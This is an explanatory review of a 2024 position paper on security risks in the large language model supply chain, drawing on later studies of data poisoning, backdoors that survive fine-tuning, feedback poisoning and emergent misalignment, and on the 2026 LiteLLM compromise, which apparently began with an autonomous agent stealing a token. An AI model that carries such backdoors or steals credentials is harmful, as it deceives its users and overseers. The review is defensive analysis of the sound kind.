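# "Large Language Model Supply Chain: Open Problems From the Security Perspective" (Hu et al., 2024)

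## What the paper is and what it counts as a supply chain risk

A large language model (LLM) is a program that has learned to produce text by training on very large amounts of it. Most people use one through an application such as a chatbot, a coding assistant or a phone app. The application depends on the people who gathered the training data, the company that trained the model, the volunteers who maintain the software libraries, and the websites that distribute the data, models and libraries. The *LLM supply chain* is all the data, software, models, organisations and people that an LLM application depends on, and the links between them. Each dataset, library, model or application in it is a *component*. An *upstream* component supplies something that a *downstream* component depends on.

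*Large Language Model Supply Chain: Open Problems From the Security Perspective* (Hu et al., 2024) is a position paper that traces the supply chain from data providers to end users and names 12 security risks, numbered R1 to R12. It is a few pages long, with one figure and 27 references, and reports no new experiments. Its four authors are Qiang Hu of the University of Tokyo, Xiaofei Xie of Singapore Management University, Sen Chen of Tianjin University, and Lei Ma of the University of Tokyo and the University of Alberta. For most of the risks, they cite one or two earlier works. Five of the references are their own studies of deep neural networks, four of them from 2022 or earlier, so some of the evidence comes from systems older and smaller than the language models the paper is about.

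The paper has two versions. Hu and colleagues posted the first on the preprint server arXiv on 3 November 2024. The second came out in June 2025 in the companion proceedings of ISSTA, a conference on software testing and analysis, with Lili Quan as an additional author. It gives the number of surveyed papers as 57 instead of 59, drops "We are the first" from the list of contributions, and adds the influence chain, a notation for how a risk passes from one component to the next. arXiv has only the 2024 version.

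### Working back from the end user

Hu et al. identified the supply chain's components by working backward from the user. A user looks for an application in an app store, so the store is upstream of the user. The application is upstream of the store, and the model and other software are upstream of the application. Hu et al. repeated this step for each component until they reached sources where, in their words, "we choose to stop based on the relevance". The result is a dependency graph, which shows components as points and dependencies as lines between them. They give no rule for what is relevant, and their choice of where to stop affects which risks they cover. None of the 12 risks concerns chips or cloud servers, though every model needs computing hardware.

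The graph has three phases. Imagine a phone app that explains tenancy agreements to renters.

The first phase is dataset construction. Analysts collect contracts, court decisions and forum posts from data providers and remove duplicates and errors. Labellers, who may be people or programs, attach the right answer to each example, such as whether a clause about deposits is lawful. The team usually has more text than it can handle, so a selection tool may pick out part of it. Anyone who can add harmful examples to this data can carry out *data poisoning*, which affects every model later trained on it.

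The next stage is model preparation. A team can train a model from scratch or download one from a *model hub*, a public site for sharing models, such as Hugging Face. It can use a downloaded model as it is or *fine-tune* it, which means training it further on a smaller, specialised dataset. Suppose the tenancy team fine-tunes a model. It writes its training program with third-party libraries and an AI framework (ready-made software for building and training models, such as PyTorch), tests the fine-tuned model, and gives it to the application developers with a test report. If the downloaded model contains a *backdoor*, hidden behaviour that appears only under a condition the attacker chose, the team may well pass it on without noticing.

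Then the developers build the application. The model is too big for a phone, so they shrink it, perhaps by quantization, which stores its weights with fewer bits. They combine it with other software, such as a module that reads photographed contracts, and upload the package to an app store. If the renters' questions later go into another round of fine-tuning, data from users at the end of the chain feeds back into its beginning.

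| Risk | Where it enters | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Dataset construction** | | |
| R1 | Data selection | Attackers craft samples that automatic selection tools prefer |
| R2 | Data cleaning | Harmful samples get past simple filters |
| R3 | Data labelling | People make mistakes, or attackers fool labelling tools |
| **Model preparation** | | |
| R4 | AI frameworks | Flaws or tampered functions reach the finished application |
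| R5 | Third-party libraries | As for R4, through other people's code |
| R6 | Training techniques | A training method weakens the model after compression, or attackers exploit the method |
| R7 | Conflict between pre-training and fine-tuning data | The model forgets earlier knowledge and may lose its defences |
| R8 | Model hub | A harmful model slips past the hub's security scan |
| **Application building** | | |
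| R9 | Model optimization | A backdoor stays dormant until someone compresses the model |
| R10 | Other software components | A faulty part misleads the parts that depend on it |
| R11 | User feedback | Harmful samples from users enter later training |
| R12 | Unknown tasks and data | Real use differs from anything in the tests |

Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2024) divide the field differently in *Large Language Model Supply Chain*, a much longer research agenda that shares its main title with Hu et al.'s paper. Their three layers are infrastructure (computing resources, datasets and tools), the foundation model (training, testing, release and maintenance) and applications (what people build on the model). They formally define the supply chain as a system S = (C, D), where C is the set of components and D is the set of dependencies between pairs of them. They describe nine kinds of dependency,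 including dataset to model, model to model (as when someone merges two models) and tool to application.

The two schemes cover different risks. Wang and colleagues include hardware, and they write that a weakness in computing resources could compromise training and spread from there. But none of their nine dependencies runs from the application back to the data, as R11 does. Hu and colleagues say that Wang and colleagues' agenda treats each component separately and that the dependencies remain unclear. The agenda's text dated November 2024 seems to contradict this, since it lists the dependencies one by one and warns that trouble in any component can set off a chain reaction. Hu and colleagues may have read an earlier draft.

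OWASP, a non-profit organisation that publishes widely used lists of software security risks, separates supply chain risks from data and model poisoning, which neither scheme does. *LLM03:2025 Supply Chain* is one entry in its list of ten, and "Data and Model Poisoning" is the next. OWASP admits that the entries overlap, and the supply chain page includes a poisoned public dataset among its examples. OWASP (2026) issued a new edition on 3 August 2026, and according to SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications*, the two are still separate categories, ranked below prompt injection, sensitive information disclosure and excessive agency.

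Hu and colleagues treat poisoning as one of the risks that can pass down the supply chain. This view is better for tracing a harm, because a poisoned dataset and a tampered library can both reach the renter through the same app. OWASP's split between poisoning and supply chain risks is more useful for choosing a defence. For example, a signed inventory of components would help the tenancy team spot a swapped library, but it wouldn't help with poisoned examples that were already in a dataset when its owner signed it.

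### Attack paths, and the cases that fit badly

Hu and colleagues look for "attack paths that originate from upstream components and target downstream users". Taken literally, this definition requires an attacker, an upstream point where the attacker acts, and a downstream user who is harmed. R1 fits well because an attacker plants samples that a selection tool is likely to choose, a model learns from them, and the people who use the model are harmed.

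R7 fits only in part. It mainly concerns forgetting, where a model that learns from new, narrower data can lose some of what it knew before, without anyone intending it. The paper then adds an attacker who chooses fine-tuning data to break the original model's defences. R12 involves no attacker, and it is hard to identify an upstream component in it. The problem is that developers test on the data they have, and users then submit inputs those tests didn't cover, such as a renter's photo of a mooring contract for a houseboat.

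Other risks in the list also include accidents. R3 includes honest labelling errors, R4 includes programming mistakes in frameworks, and the example for R10 is a car's camera that records unreliable images. The authors switch between "security" and "reliability" without distinguishing them. Their list would better fit a looser definition of a supply chain risk as a flaw, planted or accidental, that enters at one component and harms someone who depends on it, though R12 fits even this definition poorly. The looser definition would also make the paper less of a security paper, since the usual security questions (who could do this, and what would they need?) don't apply to accidents.

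R11 complicates the direction of supply. As Hu and colleagues point out, when a provider trains on its users' prompts and the answers to them, the users are the suppliers and the provider is the recipient. The same company or person can therefore be upstream in one link and downstream in another. A renter who poisons the feedback can harm the provider first and then the other renters.

The definition excludes one kind of attack, in which a customer uses an API (the interface by which one program sends requests to another) to collect a model's answers in bulk and then trains a rival model on them. Developers call such training *distillation*. Here the downstream party harms the upstream one, and nothing in R1 to R12 covers it. In September 2026 three US security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, issued a joint advisory accusing six Chinese companies (DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax,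 StepFun and Z.AI) of "industrial-scale" distillation. The agencies say the companies have extracted billions of tokens (the pieces of text that models process) from American models since at least late 2024, partly through proxy services that get around regional restrictions. The agencies accept that distillation is a legitimate research technique, but object to the scale, the restricted capabilities taken and the breach of the providers' terms of use.

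If the accusation is right, the American models are also upstream components of the Chinese ones, although the American companies never agreed to supply them. Anyone who builds on one of those Chinese models then has a longer supply chain than its documentation is likely to show. Among other remedies, the NSA, CISA and FBI recommend that American companies subtly alter their answers when they suspect distillation, so that the answers are less useful as training data. This remedy is odd because, in the 2024 paper's terms, it has a supplier deliberately degrade the data of a party downstream.

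### Privacy and licences

Hu and colleagues mention privacy leakage once, in a list of known dangers in training data, but do not include it among their numbered risks. Their definition would cover it, because a privacy attack can follow exactly the path they describe. *Be Careful When Fine-tuning On Open-Source LLMs* (2025) gives experimental evidence that the creator of an open model can plant a backdoor in it and later use the backdoor to recover private data that someone else used to fine-tune the model. The creator only needs to send the fine-tuned model questions and read its answers. Under ideal conditions, the researchers recovered nearly all of the training queries word for word, and the attack worked better on larger models. They tried two defences, a simple detection method and adding noise during fine-tuning, but neither was fully effective.

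The result holds under "ideal conditions" and doesn't measure how often anyone does this outside a laboratory. Still, it shows another risk of downloading a model. The tenancy team might worry that the model would harm its users, and overlook that whoever uploaded the model could obtain the team's file of confidential client questions.

The paper does not discuss licences, although both Wang and colleagues and OWASP treat them as part of the subject. In *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain*, Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026) traced 124,278 chains from a dataset through a model to an application. They then examined chains in which all three carried a permissive licence label such as MIT or Apache-2.0. These licences let anyone reuse a work if they keep the licence text and copyright notices with it. In these chains, 96.5% of the datasets and 95.8% of the models lacked the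 licence text. Where a model had complete licence documentation, only 5.75% of the applications built on it kept the notice. Ordinary software practice is better, since 74.2% of the applications had both the licence text and a copyright notice for their own code.

Jewitt and colleagues counted missing files rather than lawsuits, and they call the legal position of a work with a licence label but no licence text ambiguous. If the permission fails, ordinary copyright applies, and the tenancy app may have no right to include its own model. Although no attacker is involved, a defect upstream exposes people downstream to legal risk they did nothing to cause, which is much closer to a supply chain risk than R12 is.

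### The argument, and whether research really neglects the chain

The case for looking at the whole chain rests on four premises, which the authors spread over the paper without numbering them:

1. Security research on language models concentrates on the model.
2. A secure model does not make a secure system.
3. Flaws in upstream components reach the parties downstream.
4. Checking the components one by one misses some risks.

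Hu et al. conclude that the whole supply chain needs assurance, which they say requires a way to measure how much one component influences another. Some of their evidence is weak. To show that dangers lie outside the model, they cite the AI Risk Repository, a database hosted at MIT, for the statement that "most safety issues (24%)" arise at the system level. That share is not a majority, though it could be the largest single group.

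The 2024 version gives numbers for checking the first premise. Of the 59 papers Hu and colleagues looked at, 19 dealt with model-level security and 24 with ChatGPT alone, which leaves 16, a little over a quarter. All 59, however, come from the agenda by Wang and colleagues and three other surveys, which review the trustworthiness or evaluation of models. Papers drawn from reviews of models will mostly be about models. Hu and colleagues also don't explain how they chose the 59. ChatGPT is a finished product with a model inside it, so a study of ChatGPT is narrow in a different way from a study of a bare model.

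A better sample exists. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Lifting the Veil on Composition, Risks, and Mitigations*, searched four scholarly databases for work from January 2018 to December 2024, followed the citations in both directions and ended with 238 papers. Of these, 218 address what they call artifacts, meaning data, models, prompts and code. Applications appear in 66, platforms such as model hubs and cloud services in 11, and the toolchain in 8. (They print the first figure as 71.9%. That is its share of all 303 mentions, since one paper can cover several components; as a share of the papers it is 92%.)

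These counts show very little work on training frameworks, quantization tools and model hubs, which is where R4, R8 and R9 belong. This is a narrower claim than the one Hu and colleagues make. Datasets and code are artifacts too, so the counts cannot show that researchers looked only at models. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) describe a similar gap in *SoK*. They write that research has addressed adversarial attacks, jailbreaks and backdoors but has overlooked vulnerabilities in the underlying software.

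The premise has also aged. It is roughly right about tools and platforms as of late 2024, but by the end of 2026 it would need rewriting. *Understanding the Supply Chain and Risks of Large Language Model Applications* (Ma, Quan and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up on real applications that Hu, Xie, Chen and Quan worked on, came out only a month after the revised paper. *A First Look at Model Supply Chain From the Risk Perspective*, on the programme of a large software engineering conference in April 2026, maps 1.82 million models on Hugging Face and 0.54 million dependencies between them. The field also has its own workshop, LLMSC. The organisers scheduled *The 2nd International Workshop on Large Language Model Supply Chain Analysis* for July 2026 and plan a third for 2027, with a scope that now includes software agents, plugins and the servers that connect models to outside tools. None of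 these is among the 12 risks.

The paper seems to have played a small part in this shift. Its reception has been modest, and a recent citation credits it with things it does not contain. In *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain*, a study of how developers reuse models that security scanners have marked as unsafe, Nguyen, Le and Babar (2026) write one sentence about it, saying that Hu and colleagues identified provenance, integrity verification and dependency management as unresolved issues. Dependencies are the paper's subject, but neither version uses the term "provenance" (the record of where a component came from) or "integrity verification" (checking that nobody has altered a component since its supplier released it). The closest Hu and colleagues come is when they advise checking a downloaded model carefully before fine-tuning it and call for stronger scans of uploaded applications.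 Such scans look for dangerous code inside a file, and a file can pass without anyone knowing who made it.

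## Risks that enter through data, fine-tuning and user feedback

Five of the 12 risks concern the data and feedback a model learns from: data selection (R1), data cleaning (R2), labelling (R3), conflicts between pre-training and fine-tuning data (R7) and user feedback (R11). Hu and colleagues support the first four mostly with studies of image classifiers and other systems that are not language models. They cite nothing for R11. Most of these risks still apply to language models, though often for reasons other than those the paper gives.

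### Data selection and cleaning (R1 and R2)

An attacker who knows which samples a data selection tool prefers can craft malicious samples that the tool will select. In the paper's example for R1, the tool favours samples that a model is uncertain about. The attacker hides a backdoor in samples on which several common models are uncertain, and the tool then picks them for the dataset.

The evidence comes from two 2023 studies of test selection, one by Sun and colleagues and one by Qiang Hu with other co-authors. Test selection means choosing which inputs to label for testing a classifier, a program that sorts inputs into categories. An attacker who fools a test selector distorts the test result but does not directly change the model. Test selection also favors uncertain samples, which may not be true of data selection for pre-training, the first stage in which a model learns from general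 text. Pre-training filters usually keep pages that look like good writing and drop odd ones. An attacker would therefore have to write fluent, informative pages, which is probably easier than writing confusing ones.

*Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) examines public discussion sections, where anyone can add text to somebody else's web page. It uses an analysis called HALFLIFE to estimate whether such text survives web crawling and data curation, and concludes that text can feasibly enter pre-training data this way.

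DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026) documents a case outside the laboratory. This audit of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that many developers train models on, found content from the Pravda network, a group of pro-Kremlin websites. The network has used AI tools to publish millions of pieces of propaganda, almost certainly to shape language models' answers. The presence of this content in the archive doesn't prove that it changed any model, because developers filter the archive before training on it.

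R2's first claim about data cleaning is that the tools are simple, often a set of rules, and that attackers can get harmful samples past them. The cited example of a rule-based tool is Rotom, a 2021 framework for jobs such as matching database records. This is an odd choice, since the Rotom paper's title calls it "meta-learned". Other work supports the claim better. Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research*, found that an AI model, given enough attempts, could write training data that passed a safety screen and still made a small research model misaligned, meaning that it behaved in harmful ways its developers didn't intend.

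The paper's second, vaguer claim is that even data that is safe for training might cause problems in a later component. The paper gives no example, but a 2026 experiment on diluted poisoned data provides one.

### How much poison it takes

Developers used to take comfort in the assumption that an attacker had to control a fixed share of the training data, such as 0.1%, which would make larger datasets harder to poison. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested this assumption. The team, mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, trained models from scratch with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters (the numbers that a model adjusts as it learns). They trained each size on about 20 tokens per parameter, with 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents scattered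 through the data. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount of data. They ran each of the 24 combinations three times, for a total of 72 models.

Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by a fixed trigger string and then gibberish. A model with the backdoor would write normally until the trigger appeared, then produce gibberish. The researchers measured the effect with perplexity, which is higher when text is less predictable, and counted a rise of more than 50 after the trigger as a success. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size tested, raising perplexity by more than 200.

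The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them came to 420,000 tokens. The largest model trained on 260 billion:

420,000 ÷ 260,000,000,000 ≈ 0.0000016, or 0.00016%

That is one token in about 620,000. For the smallest model, which was normally trained on 12 billion tokens, the poisoned share was 0.0035%. The largest model was thus trained on over 20 times as much clean text, but it learned the backdoor just as well.

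The number 250 may not hold for other attacks or larger models. Producing gibberish is easy to learn and does limited harm, and leading models are much larger than 13 billion parameters. Souly and colleagues also didn't test whether the backdoor would survive post-training, the later stages that turn a raw model into an assistant. In a side experiment, further training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor that switched the model from English to German.

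In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested whether a backdoor planted during pre-training survives later training on clean data (the first author, Xinyan Hu, is not the Hu of the 2024 paper). They pre-trained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of partly poisoned text, then used clean data to turn them into agents that run commands on a computer. The backdoor made the agent fetch and run a program of the attacker's choice. With 0.1% of the pre-training text poisoned, the 4-billion-parameter agent did so at least once in 32 tries on 92.7% of test prompts, compared with 13.1% for the smallest agent. The trigger was a file path containing a company's name, which could easily occur on that company's own computers. When the trigger was a rare string of symbols instead, the rate for the largest agent was only 10.5%.

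Smaller doses, which the researchers tested only with the rare string, worked even less well. At 2,500 documents, or 0.0005% of the text, the backdoor fired on 1.4% of prompts in a single run. Those documents contain about 500,000 tokens, slightly more than the 420,000 in the gibberish experiment. Roughly the same amount of poison therefore produced a reliable backdoor in the gibberish experiment but a weak one in this study, where the behaviour was more complicated and had to survive post-training.

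Clean data can even help the attacker. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) told a model to answer only in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The lists contained no German, and a fresh copy of the model fine-tuned on them never answered in German. The researchers then repeated the fine-tuning with 100,000 clean lists added, which the model had written for other users without the German instruction. The copy then answered 72% of Michael's questions in German but never answered other users in German.

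The likely explanation is that the poisoned lists always combine the task (continuing a list of numbers) with the name Michael, so the model can't tell which of the two goes with the hidden trait. It attributes the trait to the task, which is the larger feature. The clean lists rule this out by presenting the task without the trait, and only the name is left. Clarke and colleagues express the idea in a formula for L, the fraction of the trait that the model displays when it meets the trigger:

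L = 1 / (1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q·n_c))

Here n_p and n_c are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and q measures how closely the clean examples resemble the poisoned ones, from 0 to 1. The constants a and c measure how hard it is to change the model's response to the task and to the trigger. With the researchers' illustrative values (a = 50, c = 1,500), 5,000 poisoned examples alone give L ≈ 0.03. Adding 100,000 closely matched clean examples raises L to 0.76, while adding unrelated ones (q = 0) leaves it at 0.03, no matter how many are added.

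The researchers saw the same effect with harmful behaviour. They fine-tuned a model on examples of cheating at tasks, with an instruction that asked for cheating. Given that instruction, the model then gave misaligned answers to 6.7% of unrelated questions. When clean examples were mixed in, the rate was 15.7%. The researchers used small models and purpose-built data, and didn't test pre-training. Still, the result makes R2's vague second claim specific. A supplier can test a batch of data, honestly find nothing wrong, and sell it to a customer whose own clean data activates the backdoor.

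### Labelling (R3)

Hu and colleagues use image classification as their example of accidental labelling mistakes, citing a 2021 study by Northcutt and colleagues of label errors in standard test sets. But for attacks on automatic labelling tools, they cite a 2021 paper on using a language model, GPT-3, to label data.

Pre-training needs no labels, because the next word of the text serves as the right answer. Labels matter in fine-tuning and testing, when people write sample answers, choose the better of two answers, or mark the model's work. If the labellers for the tenancy app wrongly believe that a deposit clause is lawful, the model will learn their mistake, and its wrong answers will be scored as correct on any test set they also labelled.

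Adding correctly labelled data doesn't always undo the effect of wrong labels. In another experiment, Clarke and colleagues took 500 images of the handwritten digits 0 to 4, put a small white patch on each and labelled them all 7. A small classifier trained on these images mistook 9.8% of patched 5s, 6s, 8s and 9s for a 7. After the researchers added 9,000 correctly labelled images of 0 to 4 without the patch, the figure rose to 60.5%.

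This result also comes from an image classifier, but a fine-tuning experiment by Souly and colleagues suggests the same for language models. They paired harmful requests that contained a trigger with compliant answers, which amounts to giving the requests the wrong label. Whether the backdoor worked depended largely on the number of these pairs, both with 1,000 other fine-tuning examples and with 100,000.

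### What fine-tuning can undo (R7)

R7 groups three problems into one risk: a fine-tuned model can lose knowledge, its safety training can weaken, and a backdoor can appear or persist. These problems have different causes, and a developer would test for them differently.

The evidence on lost knowledge comes from Li and Hoiem's 2017 work on image models and from a study of test selection by Qiang Hu and others. Language models can forget too, since fine-tuning changes the weights that hold what they learned before. But the loss can be very small. In *LLM Hypnosis* (2025), Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues fine-tuned a model on 2,000 rated answers, a tenth of which taught it falsehoods, and its score on a general knowledge test fell from 63.2% to 62.9%. They trained only a small set of added weights, which tends to limit forgetting.

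The risk that fine-tuning weakens a model's safety is better documented. *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!* (Qi et al.) came out in October 2023, a year before Hu et al. posted their paper. It would have been a more direct source for R7 than any work on images, but Hu et al. don't include it in their 27 references. Later researchers found that narrow fine-tuning can have broad effects. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupre la Tour et al., 2026) extended an earlier finding that a model fine-tuned on deliberately insecure code gives malicious answers to questions unrelated to code.

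The severity of the effect depends heavily on which examples are used for fine-tuning. In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026), fine-tuning on one 5% subset of the harmful data produced misaligned answers up to 60% of the time, while another subset of the same size produced them only 20% of the time. This matters for R1 too, because a selection tool that doesn't account for safety could pick either subset. The percentages are rough. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) warns that such tests often use about fifty questions, and sometimes fewer than ten, so the result can change with the choice of questions.

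"Distribution conflict" may also be the wrong name for this problem. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) measured how far test questions were from harmful fine-tuning data in the original model's internal representation. Questions closer to the data drew more harmful answers, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 between distance and harmfulness over 12 combinations of model and dataset. Forgetting, by contrast, mostly affects what the new data leaves out. The tenancy team should therefore test its model's safety on questions about renting first, and on general questions as well.

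Fine-tuning a downloaded model on clean data does not always remove a backdoor. In *MetaBackdoor* (2026), a planted backdoor that reveals the system prompt (the operator's hidden instructions to the model) still worked about 40% of the time after the model was fine-tuned to sort news stories. The model sorted stories almost as well as one without a backdoor (91.55% against 91.68%). In *Be Careful When Fine-tuning On Open-Source LLMs*, the backdoor that steals private data extracted more of it the longer the victim fine-tuned, because the model memorised the data better.

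Gloaguen, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Watch Your Steps*, went further and built models that behave well until somebody fine-tunes them. The tenancy team could test such a model thoroughly on arrival, find nothing, and then activate the harmful behaviour by fine-tuning the model on the team's own harmless contracts.

### User feedback (R11)

User feedback looks hard to exploit because users can only ask questions and rate the model's answers, and there are thousands of honest ratings for each dishonest one.

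Hillel and colleagues simulated a user who asks questions that sometimes lead the model to give a false answer, then rates the false answer up and the true one down. They updated a model with 7 billion parameters on 2,000 examples of feedback, one in ten of them malicious, and then questioned it as any other user might. One of the falsehoods was that an invented animal called a "wag" exists. In multiple-choice questions, the model chose the false statements about invented things 5% of the time before the update and 65% afterwards. For fake financial news, 100 malicious ratings among 10,000 ordinary ones were enough to raise the rate from 34% to 73%. As with the 250 documents, the number of poisoned examples mattered more than their share.

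The attack was much weaker when the model answered in its own words. With up to 5,000 examples, the model went back to its old answers about the invented animal and the financial news. Even when half of 10,000 ratings were malicious, only 16% of its answers contained the falsehood. Insecure code was the exception and the more worrying result, since 60% of the programs the updated model wrote skipped a standard security check. Hillel and colleagues suggest that it is easier to strengthen a habit a model already has than to teach it a new claim. They didn't test a commercial service, which may have safeguards that catch coordinated ratings.

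### The paper's advice on data

Hu and colleagues advise data collectors to be careful with automatic selection and cleaning tools, because attackers can easily fool them. The warning is right, but developers of large models can't do without these tools, because a person reading 250 words a minute without a break would need roughly 1,500 years to read 260 billion tokens. The advice is more practical for fine-tuning, where the tenancy team could read at least a good sample of a few thousand examples.

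Hu et al. also recommend that suppliers pass on information about the data's distribution, such as a list of the most frequent tokens. A developer can use this list to see which languages a dataset contains, whether it is mostly conversation or computer code, and whether legal terms are common. The tenancy team could compare it with a list from its own contracts, see how far the two datasets differ, and plan its tests accordingly. Hu et al. intend the list for this kind of comparison, which helps with lost knowledge.

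The list would be almost useless against poisoning because a trigger can be far too rare to appear on it. By a common rule of thumb, the thousandth most frequent English word makes up about 0.01% of a text, or 26 million occurrences in 260 billion tokens. A trigger that occurs once in each of 250 documents occurs only 250 times. The gibberish is no easier to detect, because Souly and colleagues drew it at random from a vocabulary of about 200,000 tokens, so each token gained less than one occurrence on average.

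Counting words is more promising in a small dataset. *A Study of Backdoors in Instruction Fine-tuned Language Models* (Raghuram, Kesidis and Miller, 2024) proposes a defence that uses word counts to find trigger words in fine-tuning data. If 250 of 5,000 examples contain the same strange word, and nearly all of them have the same label, the word will probably stand out. But this defence needs the dataset itself, not just a list of the top tokens. It would also have more trouble with a trigger that looks ordinary, such as the name Michael or a common file path.

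Other researchers address poisoning more directly. Clarke and colleagues propose removing templates and tags that identify each source before mixing data from several sources, so that these markers can't become triggers, but they haven't tested this. Xinyan Hu and colleagues think checking an agent's commands before they run is more practical, because the agent has to issue the harmful command whatever the trigger was.

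## Risks that enter through software libraries, model hubs and applications

The paper's second premise is that a secure model does not make a secure system. Poisoned data harms people by changing what a model learns, but software can harm them without changing the model at all. Four of the paper's risks concern software: AI frameworks (R4), third-party libraries (R5), model hubs (R8) and the other programs in an application (R10). The paper offers little evidence for the premise, but events in 2026 provided plenty of it.

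### Frameworks and libraries (R4 and R5)

Hu and colleagues discuss R4 and R5 together. They say that a programming error in a framework may only show up in the finished application, and they cite a 2019 study that all four of them worked on, which found serious prediction errors in AI applications running on websites. They also say that attackers can change a framework's functions and hide a backdoor in a model file to get at users' information. For this they cite the home page of ModelScan, a program that checks model files for dangerous code. The scanner's existence suggests concern about such attacks, but it isn't evidence of how often they happen.

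Wang and colleagues provide better evidence in their 2025 study of 529 vulnerabilities reported in 75 LLM projects between January 2023 and October 2024. Half (50.3%) were in the application layer, mostly in user interfaces, 42.7% were in the "model layer", and 7% were in software that handles data. The name "model layer" is confusing, because it covers programs for training, monitoring, shrinking and running models, not the models' weights. A system could therefore have any of these flaws even if its model were sound. Training frameworks, the subject of R4, account for 67 of the 529 vulnerabilities.

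The percentages are a poor guide to where the danger is, though, partly because they reflect where bounty hunters chose to look. Of the 597 reports that Wang and colleagues checked by hand, 397 came from huntr, a site that pays people to find flaws in AI software. Only ten of the flaws (1.9%) were in gateways, programs that pass an application's requests on to models from different companies, but the best-known attack on LLM software in 2026 went through a gateway, and the attackers didn't need a flaw in its code.

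### The LiteLLM compromise

LiteLLM is an open-source gateway that lets a developer call more than 100 models in the same format. The tenancy team might use it to switch to a cheaper model without rewriting the app. A gateway needs a key for each account it uses, which makes it a good place to steal keys. Infosecurity Magazine's *TeamPCP Expands Supply Chain Campaign With LiteLLM PyPI Compromise* (2026) reports that LiteLLM has more than 95 million downloads a month.

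The attack began in Trivy, a scanner made by Aqua Security that developers use to find vulnerabilities in their own software. According to SOCRadar's *LiteLLM Supply Chain Attack* (2026), an autonomous agent called hackerbot-claw stole a privileged access token from the Trivy project in late February. Aqua replaced its credentials on 1 March but didn't close off all access. On 19 March a criminal group known as TeamPCP used the remaining access to publish a malicious version of Trivy.

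LiteLLM ran Trivy as a security check in its build process. In *Security Townhall Updates*, LiteLLM's chief executive and chief technology officer, Dholakia and Jaff (2026), describe three weaknesses that let attackers in through this check. The build process didn't *pin* Trivy, which means fixing the exact version to install, so it automatically installed the malicious version. All the build steps shared one environment. The passwords for publishing new releases were stored in that environment, where Trivy could read them.

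At 10:39 UTC on 24 March, the attackers published LiteLLM version 1.82.7 on PyPI, the public index from which developers install Python libraries. Version 1.82.8 followed 13 minutes later. The malicious code in the first version ran when an application loaded the affected part of LiteLLM. In the second, it ran whenever any Python program started on the machine. According to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026), the malware searched for cloud keys, database passwords and other secrets, encrypted them and sent them to a web address that resembled LiteLLM's own. The malware was poorly written and started so many processes that machines crashed, and engineers traced the crashes to LiteLLM. PyPI blocked both versions after about 40 minutes, which might have taken much longer without the crashes.

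Accounts differ on whether LiteLLM's build system published the packages or the attackers uploaded them directly with stolen credentials. LiteLLM favours the second explanation and says its source code on GitHub was clean. A developer who read that code before installing the library would therefore have found nothing wrong.

If the tenancy app had installed one of these versions, a stranger would have held the password to its client database, but its answers about deposits would have been as good as before because the attackers did not alter any model. This strongly confirms the premise, though few security engineers would have disputed it, and the same attack would have worked through any popular Python library. TeamPCP also compromised a tool belonging to Bitwarden, a password manager. The features particular to LLM software are the number of valuable keys a gateway holds and the number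 of other AI tools that install LiteLLM without their users noticing.

### How far the damage spread

SC Media's *LiteLLM supply chain attack impacted over 2,500 organizations* (2026) takes its headline number, and an estimate of more than 430,000 affected build pipelines, from the security firm CloudSEK, which describes the figures as reconstructed exposure that still needs independent checking. The pipeline figure seems to be a count of files in an archive of the stolen data. Hudson Rock, another security firm, found 433,909 files in the archive, of which only 118,829 were records from build machines, according to eSecurity Planet's *LiteLLM Supply-Chain Attack Exposed Credentials Across 2,500 Organizations*.

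Most of the 2,500 organisations probably weren't victims of LiteLLM at all. SOCRadar examined records for 2,188 of them and found that the attackers had already collected data from 2,085, or 95%, before 24 March. These organisations must have been exposed at the Trivy stage, though LiteLLM may have exposed some of them again. That leaves 103 whose data first appears on the day of the malicious releases. SOCRadar also writes that 40 minutes of exposure meant "hundreds of thousands" of automated installs, which doesn't fit its own figure of 3.4 million downloads a day:

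3,400,000 × 40 / 1,440 ≈ 94,000

Many of those installs would have been pinned to an older version. Pinning also protected people who used LiteLLM's official Docker image, which packages the program with everything required to run it.

Mercor, a startup that recruits doctors, lawyers and other experts to help produce training data, is one company that confirmed a breach. Its customers include Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, according to *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI* (Nolan, 2026). TechRepublic's *Meta Pauses Work With Mercor After LiteLLM-Linked Data Breach* (2026) reports that Mercor confirmed the link to LiteLLM and that Meta paused its work with the company. The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026) adds that OpenAI and Anthropic opened investigations, and that the thieves may have obtained details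 of how leading models are trained.

Hu and colleagues' graph places third-party libraries in the model preparation phase, which doesn't quite fit the Mercor case, where a library harmed a data supplier at the start of the chain. The reports describe theft, not tampering, but an attacker with the same access might instead quietly change the data, which would make R5 a route to data poisoning.

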